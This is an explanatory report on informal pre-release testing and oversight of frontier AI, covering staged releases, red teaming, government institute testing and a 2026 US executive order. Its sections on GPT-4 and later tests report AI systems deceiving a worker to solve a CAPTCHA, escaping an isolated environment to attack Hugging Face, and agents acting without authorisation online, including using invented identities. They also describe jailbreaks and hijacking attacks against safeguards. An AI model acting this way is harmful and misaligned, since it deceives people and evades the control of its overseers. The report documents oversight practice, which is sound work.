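# Informal pre-release consultation and non-statutory oversight of AI development

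## What is informal oversight of AI, and who does the overseeing?

Informal oversight of AI development is influence over a developer's decisions that no statute requires. Some of it comes from outsiders, such as a government institute that tests a model before release or an investor that attaches conditions to its money. The rest comes from people inside the company, mainly its directors. Informal oversight works through promises, contracts, requests and access. Under statutory oversight, a legislature sets a duty and gives a public body the power to enforce it, and the company cannot withdraw at will.

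Most of this oversight concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, which only a few companies build. Overseers usually want to know what harm such a model could do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards, such as trained refusals and output filters, stop a model from giving harmful help. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Several developers also have a frontier safety policy, a document that lists which capabilities would trigger which precautions. Companies began publishing both before any statute required them to.

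The nearest term to informal oversight in legal scholarship is "soft law". *Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites a count by the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who defined soft law programmes as setting out expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. He found 634, about 95 percent of them published between 2015 and 2019. Most such texts are fairly abstract statements of principle. Informal oversight overlaps with soft law but also includes actions that nobody would call law, such as a shareholder's vote or an official's phone call about a launch date.

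### Two early cases at OpenAI

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published only a much smaller version. OpenAI said it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, including fake news articles and phishing messages. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to debate publication. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

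OpenAI announced its plan for further releases only in May. It would use staged release, which in 2019 meant publishing progressively larger versions and pausing after each to study the effects. (The term now also covers giving one model to a small group and widening access in steps.) MIT Technology Review described the plan as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. By OpenAI's later count, the versions had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model followed in November, nine months after the February announcement.

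Selected research partners meanwhile studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. Teams at three other institutions studied terrorist misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings could still change its plan for the full model, but the partners could not block its release. By then OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size model. Nobody enforced this restraint, which lasted for some months, and the delay could protect the public only as long as those groups agreed to hold back.

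Staged release also fails if the model leaks early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only as a hosted service in 2022. Its weights, the file that lets anyone run the model, leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI brought in many more outsiders for GPT-4. In August 2022, the month the model finished training, the company began recruiting experts for red teaming, in which testers look for flaws as an attacker would. More than 50 experts took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, in fields ranging from nuclear risk to education. The Financial Times (2023) reported that they each spent 10 to 40 hours testing over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. One tester connected the model to a literature search, a chemical catalogue and a synthesis planner,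 and used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The same steps could have started from a dangerous compound. OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model before launching it on 14 March 2023.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code and delegate to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person. In one exercise, the model persuaded a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC nonetheless found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had access to the version OpenAI launched, which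 could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the launched version.

Both exercises were OpenAI's own choice. It picked the testers and decided which versions they saw, and it could lawfully have launched without them.

### From public pledge to executive order

Several kinds of arrangement fall between a statute and no oversight at all. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for international AI rules, measures formality by obligation (how binding a text is), precision (how exact it is) and delegation (whether a third body has the power to interpret it). Parties who relax any of these reach agreement faster and with less effort, but are under less pressure to comply.

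**Public pledge.** A voluntary commitment is a public promise about how a company will develop or release AI, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. Examples include the commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 and the September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies, which Duball described as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the signatories set dates that made the accord more precise but no more binding. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

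Safety pledges can still reach court indirectly, because general consumer law forbids deceptive statements. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has moved in a similar direction. Its October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic sought marketing materials as well as documents on safety incidents, according to an unnamed source in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It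 is unsettled whether courts will hold a company to a safety pledge in this way.

A **testing agreement** between a company and a government institute sets out which models the institute may examine and on what terms. If the company stops cooperating, the government's usual remedy is to complain, privately or in public. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google did. The White House had no statutory power to make Meta sign.

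Courts enforce contracts, but normally only when a party to the contract asks them to. An investor can sue over a broken funding condition, but members of the public who would have benefited from it generally cannot. A contract may also bind the overseer, most often to confidentiality. OpenAI's legal agreement for sharing GPT-2 with partners was an early example.

A **corporate charter** is the legal document that sets up a company and divides power within it. Directors and shareholders can sue over a breach, and a state attorney general often can too if the company is a non-profit. OpenAI's 2018 "Charter" is a public pledge rather than a corporate charter. It includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does.

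An American president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, and can dismiss many of the officials who ignore it. The order can impose new duties on companies only if an existing statute grants that power, and the next president can revoke it. After a June 2026 order on frontier models, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

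How much attention a company pays to a text depends on who issued it as well as on its legal form. A recommendation from a regulator that can impose fines, for example, carries more weight than the same recommendation in a discussion paper. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 181 recommendations and 121 requirements in the 101 instruments it examined. It classed 55 of the recommendations as enforceable because the bodies that issued them have enforcement powers.

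### The overseers and their sources of influence

Government testing institutes depend mainly on access. The main ones are the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American centre was called CAISI from 2025 until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither institute can forbid a release. They offer developers expertise and some official credibility, and they report to governments that could legislate. Their own lines of authority can also be informal. In November 2026, PBS News carried *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

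White House offices, such as the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), are backed by the threat of legal power. An official there may have no authority over a particular launch, but the same administration awards government contracts, controls exports and can back or oppose a bill in Congress. A company therefore has reason to take the official's request seriously even when it could lawfully refuse.

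Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both company and government that test models or safety practices. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best known. Their influence comes from their reputation, since a favourable report carries little weight if readers think the evaluator isn't independent of the company, and from the access they need to produce a report. Reputation and access can conflict. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the possibility that auditors in a staged release could lose early access if they shared unflattering results. It proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. OpenAI made that decision itself for GPT-2 and GPT-4.

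Funders and commercial partners supply AI developers with money and often computing power. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, were large enough that the FTC opened an inquiry into them in 2024, as Keith (2026) recounted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. The inquiry concerned competition, but the developers' dependence on these partners could in principle also give the partners a say over safety, if they wanted one.

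A board of directors can appoint and remove the chief executive, and a trust can choose directors if the company's charter allows it. Boards and such trusts are the only overseers on the list with formal authority over the people who decide on a launch, and they are also the closest to the company's commercial interests.

### Where in a model's life an overseer can step in

A frontier model passes through roughly five stages before the public can use it, though they overlap in practice.

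| Stage | What the developer decides | Who can intervene, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | How much computing power to buy, and for what | Funders and partners, through conditions; boards, by vote |
| Training | Which capabilities to pursue, and when to stop | Boards; evaluators, if the company lets them see unfinished models |
| Internal use | Which staff and systems run the model, with what permissions | Boards; evaluators with continuing access |
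| Limited access | Which outsiders get the model first, behind which safeguards | Government institutes and invited testers, through findings; White House offices, by request |
| General release | When to launch, and for whom | Boards; White House offices, by request; partners that host or sell the model |

Most outside attention falls on the limited-access stage, when a developer may let organisations known as trusted partners use a model before its general release. Most pre-release review, meaning testing or consultation by people outside the development team, also happens at this stage. Review at this point can do good. Findings about GPT-4 led OpenAI to retrain it, and a reviewer might also persuade a company to narrow the first group of users or delay the release by a few weeks.

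But by then the company has already spent the money and trained the model. OpenAI began recruiting its outside experts for GPT-4 in the month training ended, so none of them could affect the decision to build a model that capable. Commercial pressure has also grown by this point, since customers are waiting and rivals have launches of their own. Adding a filter is then much easier than reconsidering the model.

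A late review can also miss harm that doesn't depend on release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that developers will use their most advanced systems inside their own companies first, and finds that governance of this use is apparently absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that public scrutiny, which often pushes companies to fix a released product, does not reach internal use. Yet internal systems help shape the next generation of public ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two had not been released to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so a review timed to its launch would have come after the attack.

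Some evaluators have since gained earlier access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations as a first step towards embedding evaluators, which means giving them continuing access to a company's internal models, systems and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unfinished versions of models, source code and training data among the materials offered. METR is to assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, another of the four, is to analyse models during training. The earlier access rests on these agreements and on OpenAI's promises under the September accord, which the company linked to the work.

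## What happens when a government institute tests a model before release?

A government test begins with an agreement, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a legal right to examine an unreleased model. The developer supplies one or more versions of the model, and the institute's staff look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. They send their findings to the developer, which decides what to change and when to launch. Sometimes the institute also publishes a report.

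### The agreements

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, described them as memoranda of understanding in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to access each company's major new models before and after release, and to research with each company how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

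Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". It kept the voluntary agreements but was to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reported. Besides testing American models, CAISI was told to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

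On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety research, but the 2026 one is about national security, and its aims include giving the government a clear understanding of international AI competition.

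The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, whereas the 2025 task list assigned CAISI "unclassified evaluations". A classified environment is a workplace and computer network approved for secret information. Testers there can use intelligence that they could not use in an ordinary office, such as reports on an adversary's cyber operations. But outsiders, and perhaps some of the developer's own staff, cannot check the work in full.

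CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which specialists from other agencies regularly give feedback and may join the tests. Their help matters because CAISI is small and unlikely to employ its own experts on every kind of weapon.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST gave no breakdown by company or date, and its wording seems to cover tests both before and after release.

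Neither announcement mentions a power to delay or stop a release, a minimum time for testing, or a duty for the developer to act on the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary.

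### What the developer hands over

The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests. If it refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn that the safeguards worked on that request, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore often give CAISI a version with reduced or removed safeguards.

Testers also need protected versions to see how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Their staff could first develop an attack on an unprotected version, then refine it against stronger defences. The unprotected versions also helped them measure the model's capabilities and score how harmful its answers were.

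Besides the models, Anthropic gave the testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on which requests to block. While they worked, the testers could also see scores from its classifiers, the separate systems that screen conversations for harmful content, so they could tell at once whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to succeeding.

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access in 2025 for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that testers could examine the others separately.

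Such access speeds up the work but makes the results harder to interpret, because real attackers don't have it. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI could find failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. A successful attack under these conditions proves that a weakness exists, but not how likely an outsider is to find it.

The developer controls nearly everything at this step. It picks the versions, builds the test configurations and decides which protections to turn off. It can also keep changing the product during the test. Anthropic supplied several early versions of its classifiers and revised them as the findings came in, as one would hope. But a test of an early version is little evidence about the final one unless the institute can test that too. ARC did not get to test the final version of GPT-4.

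### What the institutes test

UK AISI covers much the same dangers as CAISI, and it also studies whether models could evade human control. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex (2025). It found that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. Its testers could still jailbreak every model, meaning override its safeguards, although doing so took them 40 times longer than it once had.

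The institute's test of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, included benchmark tasks, cyber ranges and an assessment of safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Benchmark tasks are separate problems with known solutions. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long chain of steps, as a human intruder would. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations. UK AISI had already seen strong results from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that recent gains in cyber capability were not confined to one family of models.

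Both institutes increasingly have to test agents, AI systems that act on a computer over many steps with little human direction, and there is still no standard way to do this. In an interview for the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read the full record of its steps could miss a serious mistake along the way.

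### Tests that led to fixes

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is one of the best-documented cases of a government test changing a product. In July 2025, a CAISI team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. At first the team thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

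OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team understand how the system worked and seems to have helped its later testing. But the team attacked the product itself only after release, so for a short time the public was using a product with a flaw that the government's testers had not yet found.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards over many rounds, attacking a prototype again each time OpenAI strengthened it. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made some engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. Some of the problems came from how OpenAI had configured its products, which could let harmful content through without triggering any check. A test of the model alone would probably have missed these.

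By the end, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who did the same.

Anthropic reported that it restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, which disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's classifiers missed them. A patch could have blocked that one attack, but the restructuring was meant to deal with the whole class.

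These accounts come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which published them on the same day. Both companies had chosen to take part and wanted to present the work as a success. The institutes broadly confirmed the accounts. NIST credited the tests with "concrete security improvements", and UK AISI welcomed both posts. But the institutes also had an interest in showing that their work was useful. The strongest evidence is details such as the half-successful attack and the one-day fix, which a company would have little reason to invent.

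All the fixes changed safeguards or product security. Neither company mentioned delaying a launch or abandoning a capability because of a test. The institutes seem good at making a planned release safer, but there is much less evidence that they affect whether it goes ahead.

### Two UK tests in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September 2026. On 28 September, the institute reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on.

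This finding is in tension with OpenAI's own assessment, which reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, because a model can improve on average across one set of tests and still do worse in a scenario that the set doesn't include. That is a good reason to have a second tester with its own tests. But UK AISI published its finding after the launch, too late for customers to consider it when they first adopted the model.

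In the other test, on 28 July, UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge that involved GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, counted 19 such actions and linked 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

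The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, and it warned against reading the result as a guide to commercial use. The rate of about 8 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour. The result does show that a pre-release test can itself be dangerous, because testers deliberately remove safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in its models' behaviour and in security controls had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. On 1 October, UK AISI described changes to the security of its own evaluations and said that work remained.

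### Do the institutes get enough time and access?

The evidence from 2025 only partly supports the common complaint that pre-release reviewers see a model too late and too briefly to find much. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI described this as ongoing work not tied to any one launch. Anthropic gave both institutes access at various stages of development and kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. Testers with months of access and the developer's internal documents are in a much better position than ARC was with GPT-4.

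However, most of this work was on safeguards, which a company can reuse from one model to the next, so months of testing filters do not show how long the institutes spent testing the model behind them. Neither company stated how many days the institutes had with the final version of any model, so outsiders cannot judge whether the time was enough. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before launch.

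A more basic problem appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) and other articles reported the decision on 9 September, eight days after the launch. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had given similar American organisations access. It did not reply to IT Pro's request for comment before publication. The UK government's Cabinet Office responded that UK AISI continued to work closely with the company, and pointed to the institute's test of Astra the week before.

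One possible explanation is that Anthropic was limiting the model to selected US organisations because it could handle sensitive cybersecurity and biology research. But Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction, as Ticong pointed out, and UK AISI still tested it. The July incident had also strained the testing arrangements, though neither side has publicly linked it to the refusal.

UK AISI could presumably still test Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available and shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the work that makes Mythos 5.1 worth testing. The refusal also left UK AISI unable to check an important claim before launch. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of its simulation runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

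Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The institute had months of access in 2025 and could lose it in 2026 without anyone changing a law or, as far as the public knows, breaking a contract.

### Who gets to read the results

The American and British governments initially published some of their findings. In December 2024 their institutes released a joint account of their tests of OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized the results in each domain and linked to a longer technical report. Anyone could compare the published results with OpenAI's own claims about the model.

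CAISI has since stopped publishing such assessments. In June 2026, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD, told it to halt them while the government put a new executive order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said the White House had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. NIST's emailed copy of the announcement survives. CAISI continued to test models and brief other agencies. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

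There are reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers if it became public before the safeguard was fixed, and classified tests may reveal what the government knows about its adversaries. But CAISI had published assessments before, and UK AISI still does. A summary of what testers examined and how serious the problems were would usually reveal little sensitive information.

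Without CAISI reports, the public depends on the developer's system card. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may have left its findings out, and outsiders can't tell which.

### CAISI's money, staff and place in government

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the difference lower, with UK AISI at almost six times CAISI's funding, largely because it also counted half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brought CAISI's total to about $15 million. Either way, UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year and more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

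Testing depends on expertise as well as money. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's models. The ChatGPT Agent test shows what a small expert team can do. But five companies now have agreements with CAISI, its duties extend to foreign models, and agent tests require close reading of long records, so a team that size must choose which models to examine in depth.

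Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that an official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November there was still no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling the post on an acting basis.

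On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre was reporting informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

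Critics of the change fear that CAISI will lose its independence. The White House wants American companies to lead in AI, and its officials could soften or withhold a finding that embarrassed one of those companies. An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, since there may be no written order for Congress or a journalist to obtain. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that officials should openly explain decisions with such consequences for the public, and that they are not doing so.

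Others think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money. Its tests have counted for little in some important decisions. When the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June, Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model. Transformer nonetheless concluded that their work had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a contest among people close to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. If the testers worked alongside decision-makers, their findings might reach those officials in time.

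OpenAI has also asked for a stronger CAISI. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it proposed that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems and build up CAISI for that work, as part of a single national regime. Such a regime would presumably be simpler for OpenAI than different rules in each state. Still, the request suggests that OpenAI does not dislike CAISI as a tester, since companies do not usually ask the government to give more resources to a tester they dislike.

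Both readings could be right, because CAISI could gain influence inside government while losing the ability to tell the public what it finds. So far there is more evidence that it is losing that ability. Cairncross, one of the two officials the centre's staff would report to, was reportedly among those who told it to stop publishing. By November, CAISI had not received the hoped-for money, and its allocation was still $10 million a year.

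## What does the American testing framework of 2026 ask for, and is it used?

The White House has also set up its own testing process, in which CAISI has at most a supporting part. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to show the government their most capable models early. The agencies finished a framework on time, but the White House has refused to publish it, so the order is still the best public guide to the process.

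### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order begins by requiring the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the American signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. That phrase could refer to setting the general threshold or to deciding whether a particular model meets it, and it probably covers both.

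Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even though CAISI and UK AISI both test for biological risks. The order does not name CAISI, but CAISI's parent body, NIST, is one of several bodies that the three lead agencies consult.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer would be able to do three things:

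1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with appropriate protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to select trusted partners that will get the model early.

The early access is meant to help defenders. If a model can find software flaws that nobody has noticed, a bank or water company would want to use it before criminals can. Another part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might use covered models this way.

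The order's access period of up to 30 days comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public launch may come weeks later, and the order sets no interval between the two. Press accounts often get this slightly wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, described access "for up to 30 days before release", which most readers would take to mean public release. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for the framework, and its *Complaint* (2026) made a different mistake by describing up to 30 days of exclusive access. The order does not make the access exclusive, and because it says "up to", a developer could offer a week.

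Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against two Anthropic models. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a company that officials left off a list of trusted partners could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

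### A hypothetical model, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to trusted partners on 31 March 2027 and to the public on 28 April. If it uses every part of the process, the dates might run as follows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Is it voluntary? | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Yes | Which office to approach, and how finished the model should be |
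| February | The NSA's director decides, using the classified tests | The government decides | The tests, the threshold, the time allowed, and any way to contest the result |
| 1 March | The developer gives the government access | Yes | Which version, with which safeguards switched off, and for how long at least |
| March | The developer and officials select trusted partners | Yes | The criteria, who has the last word, and whether foreign bodies qualify |
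| 31 March | Trusted partners receive the model | Yes | How long they have it before the public does |
| 28 April | The developer launches the model | Yes, and the order requires no licence | What happens if testers have found something serious |

Suppose that on 20 March the government's testers discover that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. The developer has 11 days to add a safeguard before its partners get the model, and 39 days before the public does. The testers can tell the developer what they found, but under the order they cannot postpone either date, and the developer has no duty to act on the warning.

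The designation could also take up much of the available time. If the NSA's director took until 15 March to decide, the government would have about two weeks to test the model as a covered model, unless the developer changed its dates. A developer could avoid this by asking earlier, but the agencies would then test a less finished version.

The unpublished framework may settle many of these points. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised developers to assess how much access they would be giving and what safeguards would apply during the access period. A company that hasn't seen the framework can't do much of that assessment. The firm also warned prospective trusted partners that officials might ask them for sensitive information and a commitment to continuing collaboration.

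### How the order came about

Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration had consistently resisted proposals that might slow the industry. An article on Mondaq attributes the change in policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block a release, which is close to what Trump eventually signed. ONCD was also working on a separate plan that would require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state and local governments deployed them, but the June order contains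 no such requirement.

*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes months of infighting during the drafting and an earlier draft with a much longer review window. The White House also called off a first signing, apparently at the last moment. Technology leaders had already assembled there for a ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block.

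When Trump did sign the order, the White House contrasted it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and said the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". That claim is hard to reconcile with the selection of trusted partners, because a security company with early access to the best hacking model has an advantage over a competitor without it.

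Officials spent the early summer negotiating with companies. By 2 July they were discussing benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad, Stan reported, citing the Financial Times. On 14 July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that another part of the order had called for. The White House did not disclose the participating companies, their terms or the legal authority for the programme, according to Protect Democracy.

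On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

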